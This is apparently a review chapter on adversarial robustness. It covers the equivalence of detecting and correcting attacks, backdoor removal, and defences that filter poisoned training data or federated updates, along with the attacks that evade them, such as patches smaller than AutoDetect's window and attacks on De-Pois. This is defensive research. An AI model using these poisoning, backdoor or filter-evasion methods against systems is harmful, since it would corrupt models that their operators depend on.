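Refusing to classify an input also often does little harm. A bank's cheque reader can pass a suspicious cheque to a clerk, and the delay costs much less than paying out the wrong sum.

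But refusal is not always safe. A self-driving car at speed has to interpret the road ahead even when its input looks suspicious. Some attackers also want the system to refuse. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to screen filings. Filings that the model classifies as honest are accepted, and a human auditor examines the rest. But the company that built the model has hidden a blacklist in it, and people on the list are likely to be harmed by referral to the auditor whatever they file. An attacker who can slightly alter other people's inputs could do something similar to a detector by pushing honest inputs over its threshold.

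### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$ that returns either a class or the reject symbol $\bot$. The system is robust on an image $x$ with true class $y$, at distance $\epsilon$, if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon$$

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions. A system that rejects everything fails the requirement on the clean image. Refusal is otherwise assumed to be safe, so every rejection of a changed image counts as a success, even if the change was harmless or the attacker wanted a rejection.

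The theorem turns any such detector into a classifier with no reject option that is robust at half the distance. Given an input $\hat{x}$, which may or may not be an attack, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class that the detector gives it.
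3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an image $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let the attacker move it to some $\hat{x}$ no more than $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, it must return $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may of course find some other image $x'$ instead. But by the triangle inequality,

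$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ also lies in the region where the detector returns only $y$ or $\bot$. Since the detector accepted $x'$, the class it gave is $y$.

The classifier is therefore right on every attacked version of $x$ within $\epsilon/2$. This holds for each image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least the detector's robust accuracy at $\epsilon$. Clean accuracy does not fall, because the classifier repeats every answer the detector gives.

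The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector for distance $\epsilon$. The detector classifies the input $\hat{x}$, then searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the classifier puts in a different class. It rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier is robust on $x$ at $\epsilon/2$, so everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ has the correct class $y$. The detector then accepts the clean image and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves $x$ to an $\hat{x}$ up to $\epsilon$ away, the midpoint between the two is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and it has class $y$ because it is that close to $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ has the same class as $\hat{x}$. That includes the midpoint, so $\hat{x}$ also has class $y$. The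 detector therefore either rejects an attacked image or labels it correctly.

Tramèr states both directions for any measure of distance, but the converse does not hold for all of them. It builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at half the budget, and this requires an image halfway between the original and the attacked one. Such an image exists when distance is Euclidean or is the largest change to any pixel. It may not exist when distance is the number of changed pixels, because two images can't differ by half a pixel. With a budget of one pixel, a classifier robust at half the budget need not withstand any change, and the detector built from it never rejects anything.

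The two directions also differ in how much accuracy they lose on clean images. The detector in the converse rejects any clean image if the classifier labels a neighbouring image differently, so it is only as accurate on clean images as the classifier is under attack.

The same rule holds for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is not a valid message, and the receiver can detect the error. To correct it, the receiver chooses the nearest valid message. This recovers 000 from 010, where one bit has flipped, but if two flips turn 000 into 110, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages, and searching for the nearest accepted image corresponds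 to decoding.

The analogy also shows the advantage of declining to classify an image halfway between a cat and a dog. A classifier can be robust up to at most half the distance between two classes, while a detector can be robust up to almost the whole distance, so the advantage is real but less than twofold.

### What "slow" leaves open

For a small colour photograph, the search in step 2 covers a region of a 3,072-dimensional space. When the detector is a neural network, finding an accepted image in that region is a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution in general. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a fast robust detector exists even if no fast robust classifier does. A product team that needs only the detector, and not the classifier that could be built from it, can ignore the theorem without contradiction.

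Researchers already assume that a robust classifier exists in some form, because people recognise slightly altered photographs. Tramèr points out that the theorem gives an explicit way to build one with no more training data than the detector used. Whether a detector's results are surprising then depends on whether researchers should expect computing time alone to make a classifier robust.

Tramèr argues that extra computation probably doesn't make robust classification much easier. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an artificial task with two bell-curve-shaped classes, more robust classifiers need more data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already produces classifiers that label all the training images correctly under attack but fail on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power. The slow classifier also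 uses its extra computation only when classifying inputs, not during training, where unlimited computation might help more. This is evidence about known methods, not a proof, and researchers have constructed distributions, although quite unnatural ones, on which robust learning does require enormous computation.

Similarly, only some limits on robust classifiers carry over to detectors. If every classifier for some task, however slow, fails on at least 30% of images at distance $\epsilon$, then every detector fails on at least 30% at distance $2\epsilon$. But a proof only that robust classifiers are hard to compute does not imply any limit on detectors.

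The theorem also doesn't cover much of what people want GANs and autoencoders to do. It concerns small changes to inputs at test time, so it doesn't apply to rejecting gross anomalies or bad training data. It doesn't apply to adversarial patches either, which can alter one contiguous area of an image by any amount, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality.

### Fourteen published detectors

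Tramèr used the theorem to check the plausibility of 14 published detectors on three image datasets. All of them reported either a robust error or a pair of error rates at a stated threshold. Detectors with only an AUROC were no use, because it cannot be converted into robust accuracy. For the rest, an image can count as a failure for three reasons: the classifier gets the clean version wrong, the detector rejects the clean version, or the detector misses the attack. Adding up the rates gives

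$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate})$$

The bound is cautious, since it counts an image twice if it fails for two reasons.

One detector from 2021 had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 19%, against attacks of Euclidean size up to 4. An attack of size 4 could shift every colour value by about 18/255. The three rates add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a slow classifier then exists with at least that robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at that distance.

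The other CIFAR-10 results in the audit follow a similar pattern:

| Budget for the detector | Implied robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Euclidean) | 90% | 66% |
| 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |
| 4/255 per pixel | 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
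| 26/255 per pixel | 80% | 44% |

Only the detector tested at 8/255 stays below the classifiers. Over all three datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known, and none of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The detector tested at 26/255 is the one in the table most similar to an adversarial autoencoder. It uses a deep generative model trained as a variational autoencoder, and one of its methods is to reject images that lie far from what the model has learned.

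Tramèr thinks it is much more likely that these detectors' reported error rates were too low than that the detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough, and stronger attacks did later break several of them. The measurements may still be correct for the attacks the researchers ran, since most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks and the audit uses their results as estimates of the worst case.

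The 56% detector is more interesting because its developers did test adaptive attacks, although Tramèr concludes that those attacks were probably too weak. But the 10% it is compared with is an easy benchmark to beat. The audit took its CIFAR-10 classifiers for every budget from a single 2021 paper, and a classifier trained specifically for changes as large as 2 might do better.

All the classifier results date from 2021 or earlier, so any progress since then narrows the gaps. The table still gives targets for classifiers. The 20/255 result will no longer be remarkable once a classifier gets 81% of images right at 10/255, and the 56% result will no longer be remarkable once one gets 56% right at Euclidean distance 2.

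No future classifier could make one of the results on handwritten digits credible, however. The same 2021 detector had an implied robust accuracy of at least 74% for changes of Euclidean size 8.9, which is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn a 3 into a genuine 8. A detector that accepts genuine 8s will accept this one, which by the definition counts as a failure on the 3.

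Certified defences come with a mathematical proof of their robust accuracy, so no stronger attack can lower the figures. Their results agree closely with the theorem. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reaches 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. Doubling both distances gives 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. These figures cover only one pair of methods at two distances. Tramèr also notes that more computing time clearly helps with certification, since with unlimited time one could certify a classifier by checking every image within the allowed distance. Still, the agreement is what one would expect if the option to reject inputs did no more than double the distance at which a given accuracy can be reached.

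That factor can be useful. The best classifier of 2021 scored 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its score at 8/255 would have been between those two. The slow detector built from it using the converse would score at least 79% at 8/255, a gain of up to 20 percentage points. But it might classify only 79% of clean images correctly and reject most of the others, which few operators would accept.

### When many answers are right

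Tramèr's theorem assumes that each input has one correct label. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, also considered generative tasks, where many answers to the same input can be correct. They set up a three-round contest between a defender and an attacker with limited resources, and compared detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means answering well despite the attack. They showed that the two are equivalent for classification. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also constructed a generative task in which mitigation works but detection is provably impossible, contrary to the usual intuition that detection is easier.

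An October 2026 revision changed the paper substantially, adding a third author and a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) now compare an "adversarial defense", which fixes its model and its rule for flagging inputs before the attack, with an "active" one, which can gather data or compute for longer after the input arrives. These appear to be what the earlier version called detection and mitigation. The generative result is still a full theorem about the number of samples, and the paper also includes a counterpart about running time. The equivalence for classification now appears only as a short argument in the overview, without its own theorem in the main text.

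That argument works for classification but not for generation. Suppose an active defence exists for a classification task. The defender publishes an ordinary model $f$ and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the defender flags an input whenever the active defence would flag it, and on tails, whenever the active defence and $f$ give different answers. If the active defence can tell attacks from natural inputs, the new rule can too, half as well. If instead the active defence answers attacks correctly, any disagreement means that $f$ is wrong, so on tails the rule flags the inputs that fool $f$. This works because two correct labels for the same input must be the same. In generation, an input can have many correct answers, so a disagreement doesn't show that $f$ is wrong.

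In the generative task, every input has a level $\ell$, and a correct answer must have a level of at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$. Reaching level $\ell$ requires proving knowledge of $\ell$ different digital signatures. Nobody can forge these signatures, and they come only with samples of the data. Almost all natural inputs have low levels, and half of them are encrypted, which hides the level.

Each correct answer is also a valid, harder input, so the attacker can feed it back to the model. With a training set of 10,000 samples, the model must fail within about 1,000 rounds, because it would otherwise prove knowledge of more signatures than it was given. The attacker encrypts the question that caused the failure and sends it half of the time, and sends a natural unencrypted input the other half. The model's expected error is then about 25% or more, and no flagging rule can distinguish the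 attacker's inputs from natural ones, because that would require breaking the encryption.

In an active defence, the defender keeps 2,500 signatures from training. If the attacker can draw at most 2,500 samples, their hardest question is at level 2,500 and needs an answer at level 2,550. After the question arrives, the defender draws 400 fresh samples, takes 50 new signatures from them and produces a proof at level 2,550. The encryption scheme allows computation on encrypted data, so the defender can answer without learning the level or whether there was an attack.

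The researchers designed this task to separate the two defences. Their result proves that detection can be strictly harder than mitigation, but leaves open whether this happens in any task that people care about. The mechanism is relevant to Tramèr's assumption that extra computing time when answering adds little robustness. Gluch and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which reasoning models given more time to compute resisted many kinds of attack better, with some exceptions. For image classifiers, however, Croce and colleagues found in 2022 that none of the adaptive test-time defences they examined, a group that includes purification, improved on fixed ones under adaptive attack.

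For some classification tasks, neither detection nor correction is possible. In one example from Gluch and colleagues, a natural input consists of a public encryption key, an unencrypted bit and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, so a classifier that outputs the unencrypted bit is never wrong on natural inputs. The attacker encrypts a random bit and puts a second random bit, unencrypted, beside it. The classifier is then wrong half the time, and a defender without the secret key can neither detect the mismatch nor do better than guessing the label.

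The paper's main result generalises this. Every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers. An opponent is sufficiently small if its resources are below roughly the square root of the other side's. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and analyses which side wins.

The defender's guarantee is very weak, though. With one choice of constants, either the model errs on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the defender's flagging rate on those inputs differs from the rate on natural ones by at least 0.00005. A gap of that size could reveal an attack over many inputs, but it doesn't help decide whether to reject a particular input.

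### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Backdoors in a purchased model are a second example of correction without detection. Earlier work from 2022 showed that a malicious developer can sometimes plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a buyer can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

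Their starting point is a trick from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, choose a random number $u$ and calculate

$$P\big(P(x, +, u),\; +,\; P(y, -, u)\big)$$

To add 3 and 5 modulo 10 with $u = 4$, for example, the program computes $3 + 4 = 7$, then $5 - 4 = 1$, then $7 + 1 = 8$. If each call has a 15% error rate, the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 45%. A majority vote over many choices of $u$ therefore makes errors very rare, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

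The same idea applies to a backdoor. The attacker has prepared the model to fail on a particular input, so the defender queries the model on random inputs instead and works out the answer from those. Each random input looks individually like ordinary data, and a model with good average accuracy is mostly right on such inputs. Randomised smoothing, a common defence that averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input, fails here because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of the target.

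Goldwasser and colleagues' methods require the defender to know how the correct answers to different inputs are related. They cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. It is unclear whether the labels of photographs have any usable structure of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no secure method can work for every distribution of data, and they call their results preliminary evidence for what might work on real models. The methods produce answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but they don't aim to recover the true label of each input.

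### Where abstaining does help

Under different assumptions, being able to reject inputs helps by much more than a factor of two. Gluch and colleagues give a simple example in which the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the correct label is 1 for every number at or above some unknown threshold. Suppose the largest training example with label 0 is 412 and the smallest with label 1 is 431. Any threshold from 413 to 431 fits the data, so the learner has to guess the labels of the 18 numbers from 413 to 430. Unless all of those guesses are correct, an attacker who knows the true threshold can pick a number that the learner gets wrong.

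A learner that can abstain rejects an input whenever both labels are consistent with the training data. It rejects those 18 numbers, less than 2% of all inputs, and is certainly right about all the others. No attacker can make it give a wrong answer, whatever their computing power.

This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, because what counts as a mistake differs between the two settings. In Tramèr's setting, the attacker can change an image only slightly, and the correct label is still that of the original image. Here, the attacker can submit any number, and the correct label depends only on the number submitted.

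Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). As Gluch and colleagues summarise it, a learner that sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering, and may abstain on some of them, can guarantee both few errors on the inputs it labels and few rejections of natural inputs. This holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who submits arbitrary inputs. The 2020 paper also showed that such guarantees against arbitrary inputs are impossible if the batch is too small, so the theorem does not cover detectors that judge each input on its own, as GAN and autoencoder detectors normally do.

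The guarantee also requires the class of possible labelling rules to have limited flexibility. This is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds. Networks that classify photographs are far more flexible and could usually fit either label for one additional image, so a learner that rejected every input on which two well-fitting networks might disagree would reject nearly everything.

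## Experiments on rejecting bad training data

Tramèr's theorem doesn't limit how well a defender can filter the training set, and filtering is easier than detection at test time in some practical ways. The defender can spend hours on it, compare each sample with thousands of others, and throw away some good images with little harm. But unlike the methods that remove a backdoor without finding it, a filter has to pick out the bad samples, so it needs a model of normal data. The obvious place to get that model is the training set, which may itself be contaminated.

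Many AAE detectors rely on the assumption that the training data contain few or no bad samples. *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and Doretto, 2018) assumes that all the training data are normal, and *Beyond the Known* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues) assumes that most are. Beggel and colleagues deliberately contaminated the training set, so their paper is the most direct test of whether an AAE can reject corrupted samples while training on them, although those samples were images of the wrong class and not attacks.

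### How an autoencoder learns its own outliers

Beggel and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. Zeros, the normal class, made up 95% of the images, and twos made up the other 5%. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the data), the reconstruction error fell much faster for zeros than for twos. After 10,000 epochs, the network reconstructed both digits about equally well.

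They explain this by the size of the gradients. At first the zeros determine most of the updates, because there are 19 images of a zero for each image of a two. Once the network reconstructs zeros well, they produce only small gradients. The twos still have large errors and therefore large gradients, so they now determine the direction of training. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction of every training image, including the anomalies.

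Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. After 100 or 1,000 epochs there was still a gap between the two digits, but the network had not yet learned to rebuild zeros accurately, which took more than 4,000 epochs. Shrinking the network has a similar drawback, because a smaller network rebuilds normal images less well, which raises the rejection threshold and lets more anomalies through.

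### Refining the training set in three phases

An AAE also gets rewarded for rebuilding its outliers, so adding a prior is not a cure. It does give the defender a second place to look for them. In the data of Beggel and colleagues, anomalies did tend to get codes far from the centre of the prior, and they built a procedure on this:

1. Pretraining. The AAE trains on the whole contaminated set for 500 epochs, with every image weighted equally.
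2. Detection and refinement. A one-class SVM, a standard method that draws a boundary around the bulk of a set of points, marks about 2% of the codes as outliers. Their images get weight 0, and the AAE trains on the rest for 100 epochs. This happens ten times.
3. Retraining. The removed images with the largest reconstruction errors, the top 20%, get a negative weight. The other removed images stay at 0, and training continues for 500 or 1,000 epochs.

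The weights $w_i$ enter the reconstruction loss directly:

$$L_w = \sum_i w_i \, L\big(x_i,\, g(f(x_i))\big)$$

A negative weight therefore rewards the network for rebuilding an image badly.

The procedure discards a lot of good data. If each round removes its full 2%, ten rounds remove about 18% of the training set, and at 1% contamination nearly all of those images are normal. Because the second phase produces many false positives, Beggel and colleagues penalise only the fifth of the removed images with the largest errors. That fifth is still almost 4% of the training set, so most of the penalised images must be normal too. They argue that the damage is limited, because a network that models the normal class well will still rebuild wrongly removed normal images well.

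The results below are balanced accuracies on new images of the normal class and the contaminating class.

| Training set | Autoencoder | AAE | AAE with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros with 1% twos | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Zeros with 0.1% twos | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| T-shirts with 1% boots | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| T-shirts with 0.1% boots | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| T-shirts with 1% pullovers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
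| T-shirts with 0.1% pullovers | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The comparison between the last two columns is fair because both use the same network and rejection rule. Refinement helped in every row, most of all with pullovers, which look like T-shirts with long sleeves. Its scores on pullovers match the 0.80 of the AAE trained on clean T-shirts, so refinement seems to undo all the damage from contamination. Oddly, 0.1% contamination did as much damage as 1%, even though it amounts to only about six pullovers among roughly 6,000 T-shirts. The table doesn't give the spread between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Refinement helped more at 5% contamination, where it improved on the plain AAE by about 30% for pullovers.

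### Is the prior responsible?

The gap between the autoencoder and the AAE is much harder to interpret, because the two differed in more than the prior. The autoencoder's codes had 32 numbers and the AAE's had 2. The autoencoder could reject an image only for its reconstruction error, whereas the AAE could also reject it for an unlikely code. The autoencoder trained for 4,000 epochs on digits and 10,000 on clothing, while the AAE trained for 1,000.

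The length of training may matter most. If the autoencoder did badly because it had learned to rebuild the twos, it should have done better when there were a tenth as many of them, and against digits that were never in the training set. But its balanced accuracy was 0.68 or 0.69 in all four cases.

The training results from Beggel and colleagues look more like ordinary overfitting. With more epochs, the autoencoder flagged more and more new zeros, and at convergence it was heading towards flagging everything. An autoencoder that had merely learned the twos would instead fail to flag twos. One that has memorised its training images has tiny reconstruction errors on them, and since the threshold is the 90th percentile of those errors, the errors on new zeros will often exceed it. The gradient explanation may therefore be correct for the training images without accounting for the poor detection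 results.

In an earlier paper, *Adversarial autoencoders for novelty detection*, Leveau and Joly (2017) trained both kinds of network, each with two-number codes, on uncontaminated images of seven of the ten digits. They then ranked test images of all ten digits by how suspicious each image looked. Their measure, mean average precision, is 1 if every unknown digit ranks above every known one. A random ranking would score about 0.30, the share of unknown digits in the test.

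The autoencoder scored 0.71. The AAE with a bell-curve prior scored 0.68 using reconstruction error and 0.35 using the likelihood of the code. The second score was barely better than random because the codes of unknown digits were spread out like those of known ones. Replacing the single bell curve with a mixture of several helped little, giving scores of 0.64 and 0.41 respectively.

Class labels did help. Leveau and Joly assigned each known digit its own bell curve and gave the discriminator each code's digit label. Unknown digits then tended to land in the centre, away from the known classes, and both scores rose to 0.82. Next, they reserved the centre for a rejection class trained on random images, which raised the score to 0.89 with reconstruction error and to 0.83 with a probability computed from the codes.

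Seven normal classes are harder to model than one, so these results don't contradict the 0.91 that Beggel and colleagues report for zeros, but they make it doubtful that the prior alone produced the increase from 0.69. The refinement procedure is the best-supported part of the case for AAEs here. Neither study included an attacker trying to get bad samples past the detector.

### Auditing new data against a trusted sample

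A defender who has some trustworthy data can train a model on that instead and use it to check the rest. Smutny (2025) did this with GAN discriminators, training one for each handwritten digit on 1,000 clean images. Each discriminator receives only the image, but the label determines which discriminator checks it, so the method can catch wrong labels. For example, a 3 labelled as a 0 goes to the discriminator for 0, which should give it a low score.

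Most of the ten discriminators scored their own digit higher than most or all of the others. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated 0s from the other digits. But the discriminator for 4 scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s, so any threshold that rejected 1s and 9s mislabeled as "4" would also reject most of the real 4s.

Smutny also tested whether the discriminators could detect images with the right label but altered pixels. For each digit, the test set had 1,000 clean images and 1,000 perturbed ones, at increasing magnitudes. According to the abstract, the discriminators caught all of the perturbed images from a magnitude of 0.20, but the discussion puts the threshold for every digit at 0.3. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 grey levels. But when Smutny trained a simple classifier on a few poisoned images, the attack's success rate rose even at a magnitude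 of 0.01.

The threshold is also a problem, because Smutny set it at the average score of a separate set of clean images. If clean scores are spread symmetrically around their average, half of them fall below it, and the filter rejects half of all good images. Flagging images by coin toss would have the same false positive rate and catch half of the poison, so the filter's catch rate has to be well above 50% to show that it works. Smutny acknowledges a steady number of false positives but considers them a small burden because a person can review the flagged images. With 100,000 downloaded images, that person would have about 50,000 to review. Smutny recommends discriminators as a first layer of checking, not the only one.

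*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a threshold that wastes far less data. Its filter is built from a trusted sample, usually a fifth the size of the training set. A conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class label as well as noise, produces more samples until there are as many as in the original training set. A separate network checks that the new samples match their labels. A Wasserstein GAN then trains on the enlarged set, and its discriminator becomes the filter.

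The threshold is 1.96 standard deviations below the average score of the enlarged set. For CIFAR-10 the average was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the filter rejected anything below −0.986. If the scores follow a bell curve, the filter rejects 2.5% of clean samples.

Chen and colleagues tested four main attacks, each intended to work against more than one kind of model. One was a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned photographs are correctly labelled but slightly altered so that the trained model misjudges one chosen image. Of the other three, one used poisoned examples made by a GAN, one flipped labels, and one altered records of house sales to spoil a model's price predictions. The table gives the results with a trusted sample of 20% and one poisoned example for every five clean ones. F1 combines the share of positive cases that the filter finds with the share of its positive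 verdicts that are right.

| Attack | Accuracy | F1 | Most accurate rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, on CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Made by a GAN, on CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Flipped labels, on 862 two-dimensional points | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| House prices | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

According to the abstract, accuracy and F1 both average above 0.9. In the detailed results, both averages over these four attacks are below 0.9, whatever the size of the trusted sample.

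Even these figures overstate how well the filter works. With one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, about 83% of the data are clean. A filter that accepted everything would be right 83% of the time, and its F1 would be 0.91 if clean samples count as the positive class. The filter's accuracy and F1 on house prices were almost exactly the same. Its recall was 0.98, meaning that it found 98% of the positive cases. These three figures are consistent only if about 84% of the data are positive, so the positive class must be the clean samples. The filter therefore caught only about one poisoned record in eight. The same calculation suggests that it caught about half in the clean-label attack. These are rough estimates because the figures are averages over five runs, but they show much weaker detection than an F1 of 0.91 implies.

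De-Pois also depends heavily on its trusted sample. Accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to 70% on average when the sample shrank from 5% of the training set to 0.5%. Poison in the trusted sample lowered performance by about 10 percentage points, and it dropped quickly once more than 20% of the sample was poisoned. The sample must include examples of every class.

### Looking for a patch

A filter that scores each image by its average error can miss poison that covers only a small area. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, addresses this problem for object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. The attacker in this study blends a small coloured square into some training photographs and changes the labels, so that the trained model makes mistakes whenever the square appears.

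The square measured 25 by 25 pixels in images of 320 by 320, about 0.6% of the area. Even a large reconstruction error there would almost disappear in an average over the whole image, so AutoDetect averages the error over every 25-by-25 window and keeps the highest value. It flags the image if that value is unusually high compared with the windows of clean images. AutoDetect uses a plain autoencoder.

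The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, two standard collections of everyday photographs, and 0.941 on a set of 1,456 pictures of military and civilian vehicles. An existing method for locating patches had AUROCs of 0.633, 0.725 and 0.902 on the same collections. Three detectors designed for factory inspection were no better than guessing on COCO, probably because products on an assembly line vary much less than everyday scenes. The autoencoder was trained only on COCO but still worked on the other collections, so a defender needs few clean images of their own. For the vehicles, 99 were enough to set the reference errors.

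The window was the same size as the patch, though, and a real defender could not match the two in advance. Liezenga and colleagues varied both sizes on COCO. Against the 25-pixel patch, AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.803 with a 10-pixel window and to 0.755 with a 40-pixel one. They left training an object detector on the filtered data to future work, so it's unknown how much the filter would reduce the harm.

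### Rejecting whole contributors in federated learning

Federated learning allows many devices or organisations, called clients, to train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends out the current model, and each client trains it on its own data and sends back the changed weights. The server averages these weights and starts another round. The server has no access to the training data, so it can't filter out bad samples. A malicious client can send back any weights, and the server can only accept or reject the client's whole update.

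The server needs test data to judge an update, and a GAN can generate them. *PDGAN*, short for poisoning defence generative adversarial network, reconstructs training data from the clients' updates and measures each client's accuracy on the reconstructions. If a client's accuracy is below a set threshold, the server excludes it from that round. *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (2022) reports that auditing clients with generated data can detect and mitigate poisoning on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) notes a practical drawback: the GAN has to keep training because the data change from round to round.

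Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, object that earlier GAN defences need outside data, which the server may not have. In their version, the shared model replaces the discriminator and stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator receives a class label and learns to produce images that the shared model assigns to that class. It trains without real images and the two networks don't compete, so the method barely qualifies as a GAN. The images can look meaningless to a person. The server then tests every client's update on these images and, in one variant, rejects all updates that score below the average for the round.

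The experiments ran for 200 rounds with 100 clients, up to 30% of them malicious. The malicious clients sent random noise, reversed their updates, trained on flipped labels, or pushed their updates away from the honest average. When all clients had similar data, the filter caught every malicious update on all three image datasets. Unlike the studies of filtered samples, this one also measured the accuracy of the finished model. When 30% of clients reversed their updates, the filtered model reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as without an attack, while plain averaging reached 10%, the level of random guessing.

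The filter also rejected updates from honest clients. With no attackers, it rejected 40% of updates on CIFAR-10, because some updates are always below average. This did little harm as long as clients were interchangeable, and accuracy stayed at 88%.

The filter did much more harm when clients had very different data. On the clothing pictures, the filtered model reached only 10% accuracy even without an attack, while plain averaging reached 85%. On handwritten digits, the filter mostly kept accuracy above 90%, but accuracy fell to 11% when 30% of clients flipped their labels. These results don't fit Zafar and colleagues' description of the method as resilient to differences between clients. A likely cause of the harm is that an honest client with pictures of only two or three kinds of clothing returns a model that has become worse at recognizing the others. That model does badly on the server's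 test for the same reason an attacker's does.

### What the poisoner knew

None of these tests included an attacker who designed samples or updates to get past the filter. Smutny made the perturbations without taking the discriminators into account. Chen and colleagues let some attackers know the target model, its parameters and its training data, but the attacks did not target De-Pois. The GAN-generated poison comes closest, because its generator has a setting that trades some of the harm for a closer resemblance to clean data. This poison also produced the lowest F1 of the four attacks. Chen and colleagues used a middle setting and note that a higher one makes the poison harder for De-Pois to detect.

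Zafar and colleagues formally assume an attacker who knows the defence, but the four attacks they ran are standard ones that don't use that knowledge. All four reduce the model's general accuracy, which is what the server measures. The researchers didn't try a backdoor, which should pass that test because it doesn't change how the model handles ordinary inputs. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) similarly argues that existing defences have not been thoroughly tested against poisoned data that clients generate with GANs.

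A poisoner who knew AutoDetect's window size could evade detection by using a smaller patch. With the 25-pixel window, AUROC was 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel ones, which is close to guessing. When Liezenga and colleagues attacked one of the two object detectors with 30% of the vehicle images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size, at 39%, though they question whether patches that small can poison a model. How much the patch contributed is uncertain, because the poisoned models often made the same mistakes on images without one. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors.

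Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, attacked De-Pois by altering handwritten digits to fool both its filter and the classifier behind it. When they had full access to both networks, the system rejected or correctly classified 21% of the altered images, compared with 36% when they attacked the classifier alone. When they instead used copies of the networks that they had trained themselves, the figures were 27% and 34%. Their perturbation was very large, at 0.7, and they tested whether the altered images got past the filter but did not train a model on them.

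## Tests against attacks fixed in advance

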